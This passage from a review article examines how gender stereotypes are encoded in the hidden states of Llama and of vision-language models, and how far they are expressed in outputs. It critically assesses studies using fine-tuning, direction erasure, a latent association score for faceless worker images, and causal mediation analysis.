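Neutral completions pull the output score towards 0, just as an even mix of female and male ones does. Bouchouchi and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they define bias as a marked preference for one gender. But a model can then improve its score just by mentioning gender less often. If "nurse" went from the counts above to 10 female, no male and 50 neutral completions, its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.17, even though every completion that mentioned a gender was female.

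### Scoring the hidden states

For each layer, the team estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he". They subtracted the male hidden state from the female one in each pair, averaged the differences to get d, and calculated

g = Σ⁻¹d / ‖Σ⁻¹d‖

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how they vary from pair to pair. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to features on which the pairs disagree. "Woman" and "man" may differ in ways that "she" and "he" do not, for example, and those differences should not count as gender. (The team used a regularised version of Σ, which is more stable with few pairs.)

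The hidden-state score of a profession is calculated like An and colleagues' gender scores for names, as the dot product of a hidden state with this direction. The team took the hidden state at the end of the prompt and averaged the scores over the six descriptions. A positive score lies on the female side and a negative one on the male side. The spread across professions is then

spread = standard deviation of the scores / average length of the hidden states

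The division is necessary because hidden states tend to get longer in later layers.

Professions differ to some extent along any direction, so a spread above zero means little on its own. The team therefore drew 200 random directions for each layer and each list of items, computed the spread along each, and used the middle 95% of the results as a reference range. This is a fairly weak test, because most random directions have no clear meaning, and a direction for formality or social class might also separate professions more than chance would. The controls are more reassuring, because diseases, months, languages and colours spread out along the gender direction about as much as along random ones.

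### Before and after fine-tuning

Bouchouchi and colleagues trained on more than 12,000 examples adapted from five gender and bias datasets, including WinoBias, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. General abilities hardly changed. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 50.1% to 50.6%.

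Before fine-tuning, Llama's completions were almost exclusively female for nurses and secretaries and consistently male for electricians and butchers. Fine-tuning moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. Out of 60 completions, male ones outnumbered female ones by 54 before fine-tuning and by 10 afterwards. The scores for diseases barely changed. Polarisation fell in all three models, though less in Mistral.

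More of the completions were neutral after fine-tuning, so at least some of the improvement came from the model avoiding gender. The score of −0.17 for electricians could come from 10 male and 50 neutral completions, or from 35 male and 25 female ones. Only the second mix would mean that the model had largely stopped assuming electricians are men.

The hidden states changed less. At layer 20 of Llama, "nurse" and "librarian" scored clearly on the female side before fine-tuning, and "electrician" and "programmer" on the male side. Fine-tuning brought the two groups slightly closer together. The spread for professions and sports shrank towards the random range but stayed above it.

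The bias returned when prompts invited stereotypes. With such an instruction, the fine-tuned Llama had a polarisation of 0.39 for professions, close to the original model's 0.44 without it. This shows that the model can still produce the stereotypes, but it is weaker evidence that they would resurface in ordinary use, because a fair writer could also describe a stereotype on request. The team gave the instruction only to the fine-tuned models, so its effect on the original ones is unknown.

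### Removing the gender direction

To test whether the models use the gender direction, Bouchouchi and colleagues erased it from the hidden states at every layer and token. In the original Llama, this cut polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about the level that fine-tuning achieved. When the fine-tuned Llama was given the instruction inviting stereotypes, erasing the direction cut polarisation from 0.39 to 0.11. This suggests that the associations along this direction contribute to the gendered completions rather than merely correlate with them.

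But the intervention may also make it harder for the model to write any gendered pronoun, because the team derived the erased direction from words like "she" and "he". The completions would then become more neutral, and polarisation would fall even if the model still linked nurses with women. This is plausible because Veloso and Schütze found that Llama-3.1-8B handles stereotyped and factual gender with largely the same components. One could check whether the altered model still continues "The woman said that" with "she". Erasing a random direction would also show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the network at every layer.

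A model may represent gender along more than one direction. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) describes several directions in multilingual encoders, some of them specific to one language. In Llama, one direction per layer was enough to remove most of the polarisation from short English completions, but it may not be enough for longer texts or other languages.

A direction can also affect a model's answers without producing a gap between groups. Fuentes and Mueller found an "expertise" direction that strongly affected hiring recommendations, but they observed no significant differences in hiring rates by gender or race. The gender direction in Llama matters for bias because removing it changes the output and because professions differ substantially along it.

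### Language exercises and bedtime stories

People rarely ask a chatbot to continue "My friend is a nurse". Bouchouchi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two more realistic tasks, using the same 14 professions. The models wrote short reading texts for people learning English in one task and bedtime stories in the other. Each task had six differently worded requests, with ten completions of up to 100 tokens per request.

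Fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in the language exercises but did not reduce it in the stories. Removing the gender direction lowered polarisation in both tasks, so gender associations in the hidden states seem to influence the stories too.

The paper's examples suggest one reason for the difference. Before fine-tuning, Llama's exercise about a librarian introduced a woman called Emily. Afterwards, it described what librarians do and called them "they". A story needs a character, and Llama's story about a nurse had a heroine both before fine-tuning (Luna) and after it (Emma). If fine-tuning mainly taught the model to avoid gender, it would help least in texts that are expected to have a "he" or a "she". Also, half of the story requests are about a child who wants to become, or grows up to be, a nurse or an electrician, so the stories measure a slightly different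 association from the exercises.

Other models also show gender bias in stories. In *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) ran 14 experiments on 12 chat models and found the most gender bias in creative writing. In one experiment, the models wrote character profiles for various occupations, which were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely the characters' genders followed stereotypes. Llama-3.1-8B, which Bouchouchi and colleagues also used, scored highest at 0.84, while the others ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. Yet Llama scored no higher than 0.04 on the hiring tests, so a low score on one kind of test is evidently little evidence that a model will score low on another.

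The models also wrote more female characters than male ones overall, as OLMo 3 did in its life stories, and they gave male characters mostly stereotypically male roles or traits. Pikuliak points out that developers usually train models to give harmless answers to individual prompts, without considering patterns across many answers. A single story about a nurse called Emma is harmless, and the skew only becomes visible across many stories, when almost all the nurses are women. The fine-tuning examples of Bouchouchi and colleagues may have had the same weakness.

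Details of the setting may add to the effect. *Guilt by Association* (2026) measured how mentioning a concept with a gender stereotype changes the odds that a decoder continues with a female rather than a male word. Placing the concept in the scene without linking it to the person shifted the odds in the stereotypical direction for 119 of 124 concepts. On average, this shift was 81% as large as when the text linked the two. A story contains many such details before its first pronoun. However, the experiment used four models without instruction tuning, because chat models gave the relevant words almost no probability at that point in the text.

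### Does encoded bias predict expressed bias?

Bouchouchi and colleagues also ranked the professions by hidden-state score and by output score, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. In the original Llama, the correlation was high from the earliest layers for professions and sports, and close to zero for the controls. It remained high after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's hidden states even matched the original model's outputs about as well as the original hidden states had.

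With only 14 professions, a high correlation is easier to reach than it may seem. Suppose half were typically female and half typically male. If both the measure and the outputs separated the two groups perfectly, their correlation would average about 0.75 even if the measure ordered the jobs within each group at random. The result shows that Llama's hidden states distinguish nurses from electricians, but it is weaker evidence that they capture finer differences, such as those between editors and pharmacists.

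Earlier studies had found much weaker links. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied static word vectors, an older technique that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They measured encoded bias with WEAT, the word-level test on which SEAT builds. They then strengthened or weakened that bias and checked whether bias changed accordingly in coreference resolution and hate speech detection systems that used the vectors. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation, and in some conditions a negative one. The clearest exception was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with one of the two kinds of vector, where both tests concerned gender and careers.

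In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models, including encoders such as BERT and decoders such as GPT-2, to see whether those with larger gaps between groups on one test also had larger gaps on another. They also found mostly weak links.

Part of the problem was that the tests measured different things. Cao and colleagues first measured how closely words for women and men were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. Across the models, this had a correlation of only 0.21 with gender gaps in the toxicity of generated texts. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the correlation rose to 0.91, though this figure is based on only about a dozen models because the others were unsuitable for generating text. The same change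 helped much less with two tests of toxicity and hate speech detection, where the correlations reached only 0.04 and 0.17.

Katô and Miyao (2024) made a similar correction to the experiment with static vectors in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. One of the original WEAT tests compared mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test was about occupations. Matching the word lists helped for some measures of output bias, where they found moderate to high correlations, but they found little or no correlation with others.

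The choice of text can matter even when the models stay the same. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) returned to the RoBERTa models fine-tuned to predict occupations and retrained their classification layers. Gender compression measured on the task's own biographies accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of output bias, compared with 2.5% for compression measured on WinoBias sentences.

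Bouchouchi and colleagues attribute their stronger result to using the same prompts for both measurements, which fits this evidence. But they also asked a different question. They compared professions within one model, whereas the earlier studies compared models with one another. The two can give opposite answers, as these invented scores show:

| | Hidden-state scores: nurse, teacher, electrician | Output scores: nurse, teacher, electrician |
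|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 1, −4 | 0.9, 0.3, −0.9 |
| Model B | 5, 2, −5 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 |

Within each model, both measures rank the professions in the same order, so the correlation is 1. But model B has more encoded bias than model A and much less expressed bias. Anyone comparing the two models would conclude that encoded bias predicts expressed bias poorly.

When Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, the order of the professions stayed much the same, but the output scores shrank far more than the differences in the hidden states. Someone who measured only the hidden states could have predicted which professions would lean female, but not how much less biased the outputs had become. The strong correlation within Llama is therefore compatible with the weak correlations between models.

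Another difference is that Llama's completions come directly from the hidden states that the team measured, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues fed their word vectors into a separate system. That system then learned from its own training data and could pick up or offset bias in the process. The link between bias in the vectors and bias in the output tends to be clearer when researchers intervene in a single language model. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in the input vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, changed the bias in its downstream behaviour.

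Comparisons between models matter more to someone choosing a model or checking whether debiasing has worked, and the evidence from them is still mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to predict occupations and found that some measures of encoded bias closely tracked the bias in their predictions, while others, such as CrowS-Pairs, tracked it less closely. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also notes that a measure of encoded bias can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. A better test would measure both kinds of bias on the same prompts in many fine-tuned versions of one decoder.

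### How the results compare with BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2

In Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's study, debiasing BERT-large after pretraining left most of the gender information in place. Debiasing Llama after pretraining also left much of the gender association intact. The Llama finding is more informative about stereotypes, because a debiased model still needs to process "she" in a biography but does not need to associate "nurse" with women.

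In the closest encoder parallel, Orgad and colleagues froze RoBERTa and retrained its classification layer, which brought back most of the bias that balanced training data had removed. In Llama, an instruction was enough to bring bias back. A decoder has no separate classification layer that could account for the improvement, and it is unclear where the fine-tuned Llama suppresses its associations. Bouchouchi and colleagues measured the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Measuring it again just before each pronoun might show whether the association weakens as the model writes or whether the model produces a neutral word despite it.

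No result here is comparable to the other main finding on encoders, that gender becomes harder to extract after fine-tuning on a task. The encoder experiments trained models to predict occupations and measured how easily a probe could recover a gender that the text very probably stated. The Llama experiments trained the model to give less biased answers and measured how far professions differ along a gender direction. A smaller fall in the Llama measure therefore does not contradict a larger fall in the BERT measure.

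The Llama 2 result looks more like a conflict, since chat training narrowed the gap between female and male words in that model, while Llama-3.1-8B still had strong associations after chat training and further fine-tuning. But the gap in Llama 2 did not disappear, and the spread in Llama-3.1-8B also shrank. The two measures also differ, because the gap in Llama 2 could shrink just from female words moving away from all jobs equally, which would leave the spread across professions unchanged. Calculating the spread for Llama 2 and its chat version would settle whether the two studies disagree.

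The evidence from Bouchouchi and colleagues covers a narrow range. The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are several generations old, the prompts are in English, and the main results cover only 14 professions and two genders. Retraining all the weights might change the hidden states more than LoRA did. Bouchouchi and colleagues note that their method would be hard to transfer to French or Spanish, where even the words for "my friend" can reveal a person's gender.

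## What vision-language models encode when a person's gender is not visible

Bouchouchi and colleagues wrote their own prompts, so they could be sure that none stated a gender. This is harder with images, because hair, build and clothing usually suggest one. A female signal in the hidden states may then only reflect what the picture shows, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues used pictures of workers whose gender is not visible.

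### Faceless workers and a forced choice

The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 images for each of 15 occupations, each showing a faceless or obscured figure in a typical workplace. A human annotator checked every image and discarded those with visible signs of gender. The team then tested four open vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL2.5.

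When the prompt asked what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned a gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and it usually described the person as a man. It did so for 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners. Even descriptions without "he" or "she" may not be fully neutral, since *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that physical attributes are systematically associated with gender.

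The answers changed when the prompt required a one-word guess, "male or female". The table shows the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women and the percentage of images that each model labelled male.

| Occupation | Women in the US, % | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
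| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 85 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Most occupations dominated by women received mostly male answers, and no occupation dominated by men received mostly female ones. Text models showed the opposite pattern in stories and character profiles, where women were overrepresented. When asked to explain its guess about a florist, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but still answered "male".

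Qwen2-VL labelled 37% of the pilots female but only 12% of the hairdressers. Neither job stereotypes alone nor a uniform preference for "male" would produce this difference, so details of the pictures probably matter.

Some of those details may come from the image generator. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, found that image generators drew men 68.3% of the time for professions without a gender stereotype, but only 22.5% of the time for stereotypically female ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was not in that test, but if it follows the same pattern, its hairdressers should, if anything, look female, which would make the male answers more surprising. A request for a faceless figure might instead produce a generic male build whatever the job. Having several people guess the gender of each figure would show how ambiguous the images are.

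Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that their question is artificial. The prompt does not allow the right answer, which is that one cannot tell. It also always names "male" first, and the team did not test the reverse order. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Sathe, Jain and Sitaram, 2024) showed models images of robots doing people's jobs and offered a "no preference" option. GPT-4V and Gemini mostly chose that option, but an earlier version of LLaVA mostly chose "male", and a variant called ViP-LLaVA leaned towards "female". A model can therefore still default to "male" when offered a neutral option, but not every model does.

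### How the score detects gender in an image token

To see what the models encode, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised a score called LALS (Latent Association Leaning Score), which requires no training. It works as follows:

1. Take the hidden state of one image token at one layer of the language model.
2. Project it into the model's text space, where it can be compared with vectors for gendered words such as "mother", "she", "husband" and "him".
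3. Find the 20 gendered words whose vectors are closest by cosine similarity. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average.
4. Do this for every image token, keep the 5% with the largest scores in either direction, and average those.

If 14 of a token's 20 neighbours are female and 6 are male, its score is (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. An image's final score is the average for the most strongly gendered 5% of its tokens, or 20 tokens in an image with 400. The team chose 5% because it worked best on images of people whose gender was visible.

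Since the reference set contains only gendered words, even a patch of blank wall gets 20 gendered neighbours. The score is informative only if the neighbours of such patches are balanced between female and male. They seem to be, since ten images without people had an average score of 0.001. Adding a man to an image of an empty kitchen produced a male signal where he stood, and adding a woman produced a female one. Randomly reassigning the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal, so the score depends on which words are labelled female or male.

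The team also trained an ordinary probe on 200 images of people with visible gender. It was 97% accurate at layer 4 and 94.5% accurate at layer 16. On the ambiguous images, its estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two measures share about 27% of their variation. With that correlation, the reported p-value of 0.003 implies a sample of about 30 images. The probe learned from faces and bodies, which the ambiguous images don't show, so a perfect match was unlikely. Still, the two measures could disagree about many individual images.

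A more serious uncertainty is that the description of LALS does not specify which layers of the language model the gendered words' vectors come from. The projection in step 2 comes from Krojer and colleagues, whose method compares the image token's vector, without transforming it, with the hidden states of words in real sentences. Their method takes those hidden states from several layers, and the choice of layers could affect how the LALS score changes with depth.

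Krojer and colleagues showed that such choices can substantially change the results. When they compared image tokens with the model's output vocabulary, few tokens were interpretable in early layers, but in most models many more were in late layers. With their own method, most tokens were interpretable at every layer, though the average was only 55% to 62% for Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they have not tested how much their layer curves depend on the projection.

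### Female associations weaken before the last layer

For firefighters, construction workers and other jobs that the models treated as male, the hidden states leaned male from the first layers to the last, usually more strongly with depth. For nurses and makeup artists, the hidden states leaned female most strongly about 70% to 80% of the way through the network, where they reached 50% to 80% on the rescaled score used for the layer curves. The score then declined but stayed clearly female.

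Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers belong to a third group, in which the hidden states leaned female but most answers were male. Their score levelled off at 25% to 40% in the middle layers and dropped sharply at the end, in several cases to the male side. The drop was largest in InternVL. In LLaVA, female scores shrank towards zero without crossing to the male side.

The team assigned occupations to these groups by the sign of the score in the middle layers and the majority answer across all four models. Some majorities were slim. For example, preschool teachers count as a mismatch between hidden states and output because 53% of the pooled answers were "male", although Qwen2-VL mostly answered "female".

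No occupation had male hidden states and mostly female answers, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues take as evidence that the models suppress only female signals. But only nurses and makeup artists received mostly female answers, so only those two could have been counterexamples. The layer curves are better evidence for the asymmetry.

To check that the results did not depend on generated images, the team ran Qwen2-VL on ten real photographs for each of two occupations. The layer curves for photographs and generated images correlated at 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses (p = 0.122). The paper attributes the weaker result for nurses to the small number of photographs. But both p-values match a correlation across seven points, presumably seven layers, so more photographs would smooth the curves but not add points to the test. The nurse photographs also included doctors. The check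 supports the results for construction workers, but it leaves the fading female signal largely untested outside generated images.

### Can the late layers explain the male answers?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues call the late layers a filter and suggest that this filtering may be why the models answer "male". But a drop in the final layer comes too late to change the answer, just as changing GPT-2's final hidden state at "nurse" could not affect the pronoun.

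Much of the information may leave the image tokens long before that. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between parts of the input in several LLaVA models. In a 40-layer version, preventing the question's tokens from attending to the image in the first few layers cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60%. Doing so around layer 10 caused a second, smaller drop. Preventing the last token from attending directly to the image made little difference in most tasks.

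The timing varies between models. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that attention between image and text in PaliGemma became significant only in the last few of its 18 layers. A late change in image tokens could therefore matter more in PaliGemma than in LLaVA.

Image tokens may also lose their female signal because they don't need to keep it. The training objective that Krojer and colleagues describe scores only the predicted caption words, so it does not directly reward a late image token for representing anything. That lack of reward would explain why the female signal fades but not why the male signal persists.

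A general shift in the late layers could explain both the rise in male scores and the fall in female scores. If these layers moved all image tokens somewhat closer to male words, both changes would occur even if the model did nothing specific to female associations. Such a shift is possible, since *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that most image tokens gradually move into the region occupied by text as they pass through the network. Calculating LALS at every layer for pictures of people who are visibly women would test this explanation. If female scores also fell late in the network for these pictures, the drop would not be specific to workers whose gender is ambiguous.

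The hidden state at the last text token, just before the answer, would be a better place to look for the switch from a female association to "male".

### Removing and adding a gender direction

In an appendix, Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether the models use the gender signal in image tokens. They computed a gender direction from the average difference between female and male word vectors, then erased it from every image token at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. The model saw 20 images per occupation, and the number of female answers fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers, from 10 to 8 for librarians and from 9 to 6 for pilots, and stayed at zero for firefighters.

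The drop for nurses suggests that the female association contributes to the answer. But the team did not repeat the test with a random direction, so some of the change could come from disturbing the image tokens. The model also became less likely to call pilots female, which is a reason for caution.

Erasing this direction made answers more male or left them unchanged. If a male signal along the direction had caused the model to answer "male" for firefighters, erasing it should have produced some female answers. The model may instead answer "male" whenever it lacks sufficient evidence for "female", in which case the default could come from the language model or the wording of the question. The team also asked the models the forced-choice question without an image, which would help test this, but the paper does not report the answers.

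A second experiment added a female direction instead of removing one. The direction was calculated from images of visible women and men, then added to the image tokens for three occupations with female hidden states but male answers. At the middle layers, this raised Qwen2-VL's share of female answers from about 22% to 100% and LLaVA's to about 97%. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Adding the female direction at late layers didn't change the answers, which again suggests that image tokens have little effect on the answers at those layers. However, hidden states have larger magnitudes there, so the same addition is a relatively smaller change.

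The experiment shows that these two models use gender information in middle-layer image tokens. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because the added vector represents what visible women look like. Adding enough of it is similar to putting a woman in the picture, and even a model that does not associate florists with women should respond to that.

### Where do the associations come from?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues ran three tests of origin, all on Qwen2-VL.

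In the first, they changed the colour of one piece of clothing. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, found that even small changes of hue or background can shift measured gender bias, so a colour effect need not reflect what the colour means to people. To address this, the team tested scrubs in seven colours, and the female signal tended to be stronger for colours that people consider more feminine. The model has probably learned that pink goes with women, but the test does not show whether it learned this from pictures, text or both.

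The second test compared the model before and after instruction tuning. The same occupations leaned female and male in both versions, and the female signal declined late in both, though less in the base version. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen an existing pattern. This fits the evidence from Llama, where gender associations survived fine-tuning meant to reduce bias. But the base version had already learned to process images, so the comparison cannot separate the contributions of the image encoder, the original language model and the training that joined them.

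In the third test, the team gave the model occupation names without an image and calculated LALS for the text tokens. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female signal grew in the late layers instead of fading.

In BERT and RoBERTa, gender was easiest to extract in the last layer. The image results alone would suggest that this pattern does not carry over to multimodal models, but the text results from the same network look more like it. The text prompts were only job titles, so they contained no "she" for the model to copy. Whether gender becomes easier to extract in later layers may therefore depend less on the architecture than on the kind of token examined.

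The contrast could arise because text and image tokens serve different tasks. The model uses a text token's final hidden state to predict the next word, which may well be gendered after "nurse", but it doesn't predict words from image tokens. This explanation agrees with the finding of Voita and colleagues that hidden states in left-to-right models come to represent the next token in the upper layers.

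The comparison with the encoders has limits. The encoder study measured how easily a probe could extract a gender that the text very probably stated, while LALS measures which gendered words lie nearest to a token. The closest equivalent to the encoder probe is the probe for visible gender, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues report its accuracy only for layers 4 and 16, not for the last layer. The text-only result also comes from a single model and a few job titles.

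Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked vision-language models questions such as which gender would do a job better, and counted how often the answers treated both genders equally. They repeated the measurement for the last ten layers and found that fairness peaked before the final layer and then dropped suddenly, with or without images. This makes it less likely that late shifts in gender bias are specific to images, though it does not directly contradict the earlier results, because the study measured answers rather than associations in image tokens.

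The evidence does not support the conclusion Marin-Llobet and colleagues draw from the text-only test, that the associations originate in the image encoder and not in the language model. The image encoder finishes before the language model's first layer, so a decline between the middle and last layers must happen inside the language model. The difference between image and text tokens shows that the language model processes them differently, but it could do so wherever the associations originated. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead diagnoses gender bias by replacing activations inside the model.

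An image encoder can have gender associations of its own. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, tested a version of CLIP, a widely used image encoder trained on captioned pictures, without a decoder. It misclassified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Neutralising four attention heads near the end of the encoder reduced the overall association between gender and predicted occupation only slightly, from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. But gender was visible in these photographs, so the test does not show what the encoder contributes when gender is hidden.

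Marin-Llobet and colleagues never measured the image encoder on its own. A first step would be to probe its output before it enters the language model. Krojer and colleagues' models would allow a stronger test, because they paired each of three image encoders with each of three language models and trained only the connector. One of the encoders, DINOv2, was pretrained on images alone. If the female association for faceless florists changed mainly with the encoder, that would support the conclusion of Marin-Llobet and colleagues. If it changed mainly with the language model, the association would more likely come from text.

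## Replacing activations to locate gender bias in vision-language models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues concluded that the gender associations of vision-language models come from the image encoder. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, by a team at the Ocean University of China, attributes them to the language model instead. The team applied causal mediation analysis, the method that Vig and colleagues used on GPT-2, to eight vision-language models and found that their answers were most sensitive to changes in the language layers. But the experiment changes only a word in the question, never the image, so its design favours that result.

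### One photograph, two questions

The photographs come mainly from FACET, a dataset whose annotators labelled people's occupations and apparent gender. For a picture of a female doctor, the team asked each model "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" and the same question with "male". They recorded how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" for each question.

They then ran the wrong-gender question again and replaced the activations of one layer, meaning the vectors it produces, with a blend:

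blend = 0.4 × activations for the right gender + 0.6 × activations for the wrong gender

The effects resemble those in the GPT-2 study, but they are differences instead of ratios:

total effect = yes(wrong gender) − yes(right gender)

indirect effect = yes(wrong gender) − yes(wrong gender, one layer blended)

contribution of the layer = indirect effect / total effect

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.80 for "female doctor" and 0.60 for "male doctor", and the blend raises the second to 0.70. The total effect is −0.20, the indirect effect is −0.10, and the layer's contribution is 50%.

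As with GPT-2, the total effect does not isolate stereotypes. Given a picture of a female doctor, an accurate model without stereotypes should answer "yes" to "female doctor" and "no" to "male doctor", which would give the largest possible effect. The experiment therefore mostly traces how a model compares a gender word with a picture. Isolating stereotypes would require testing whether the model is more likely to answer "yes" to "female nurse" for a picture of a male nurse than to "female firefighter" for a picture of a male firefighter, but the team averaged over occupations.

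### Language layers and vision layers

The table gives the results on FACET, with 500 photographs per model. The percentages for the language layers of LLaVA-NeXT are calculated from the reported effects.

| Model | Total effect | First language layer | Last language layer | Vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.116 | 33% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −0.148 | 82% | 111% | 78–79% |
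| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −0.174 | 77% | 96% | 44% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | −0.121 | 11% | 50% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | −0.197 | 5% | 37% | 0% |

A contribution can exceed 100% because the effect through the rest of the model may have the opposite sign. In two newer models, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5, the last language layer contributed only about 30% and 14%.

The last language layer contributes more than the vision layers in every row. The team attributes the difference between LLaVA and InstructBLIP to architecture, particularly InstructBLIP's connector. This connector, called a Q-Former, is a small transformer that condenses the image into a few vectors.

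A simpler explanation for the zeros is that the image encoder in all these models processes the picture without receiving the question as input. Its activations are therefore the same for "male doctor" and "female doctor", and blending two identical sets of vectors changes nothing. The vision layers should contribute exactly zero in every model, so LLaVA's 34% is the result that needs explaining.

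Some of the team's other figures suggest that this 34% is a by-product of the procedure. The value is nearly the same in all 24 vision layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and in the first language layer. When the team summarised activations differently in one of its checks, these layers all came out at zero. If the procedure adds about 34 points to every layer, the last language layer's own contribution is closer to 31% than to 65%.

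The results also depend on the scale. The team describes the effects as differences in log-odds, but the total of −0.116 for LLaVA-1.5-7B is close to the −0.115 they report elsewhere for plain probabilities, not the −0.890 they report for log-odds. When they compared layers by log-odds, the effect was 2.51 for the vision layers and 2.58 to 3.00 for the language layers. On that scale, the language layers' effects are only slightly larger, and each effect is about three times as large as the total it is supposed to explain.

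Even among the language layers, a higher contribution does not have to mean that a layer stores more gender information. The team's description suggests that they intervened on a layer's complete output. If so, fully replacing that output at any language layer would reproduce the answer to the other question, because everything later depends only on it, and every language layer would contribute 100%. The layers differ only because the replacement is partial, a blend of the two outputs. After a blend in an early layer, the remaining layers can still push the mixture back towards "male" or "female", whereas a blend in the last layer feeds almost directly into the answer.

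Three standard statistical estimates of how much of the effect passes through each layer in normal operation were about zero, and the team accepts that the experiment shows where a forced replacement shifts the answer, not how bias arises. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also pairs one image with two prompts, to study what models do when a picture shows an object in an unexpected colour. It says this contrast targets the components that determine which source of information the model uses, which is a narrower aim than finding the origin of a bias.

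### When the question leaves out the occupation

The team reports that the pattern in InstructBLIP-7B reverses when the question contains no occupation, and vision layers become more important than language layers, but the full results are less clear-cut. The table shows the size of the effects, without their signs, for four kinds of question.

| What the question mentions | Total effect | Language layers | Vision layers |
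|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, occupation | 0.31 | 0.09–0.27 | 0.03 |
| Gender, occupation, skin tone, hair colour, hair type | 0.24 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gender, hair colour | 0.12 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.06 |
| Skin tone, hair colour, hair type | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

In the second row, which still includes the occupation, the vision layers already have as large an effect as the language layers. In the third row, the language layers still have the larger effect even though the occupation is gone. The reversal in the last row is tiny, and each layer's effect there is about six times the total effect. The question in that row does not seem to mention gender, so it is unclear what the team swapped.

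These results support the team's more cautious conclusion that the layer profile depends on the question and is not fixed by the architecture. They are weak evidence about the image encoder, because its activations should be the same for every question.

### Sensitive layers are not reliable targets for debiasing

To test whether developers could use the map of sensitive layers to choose which layers to change, the team weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time by scaling down weights in their feed-forward networks. The bias score was the average probability of "yes" to the wrong-gender question, and it was 0.326 before any change. The table shows the results with the weights multiplied by 0.7.

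| Layer | Size of indirect effect | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| First language layer | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Middle language layer | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Last language layer | 0.076 | 0.182 |
| First vision layer | 0.039 | 0.183 |
| Middle vision layer | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Last vision layer | 0.040 | 0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest indirect effect, but weakening it did almost nothing. The team reports a correlation of 0.33 between the two measures, but the six pairs in the table give about −0.18. With only six layers, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.8 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so neither figure shows that a layer's indirect effect predicts the result of weakening it.

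The team warns that weakening vision layers may have produced large changes because the model became worse at processing images and started answering "no" by default, rather than because it became less biased. A model that ignored the images and always answered "no" would get a perfect bias score. The team did not test whether the altered model could still recognise what was in the pictures.

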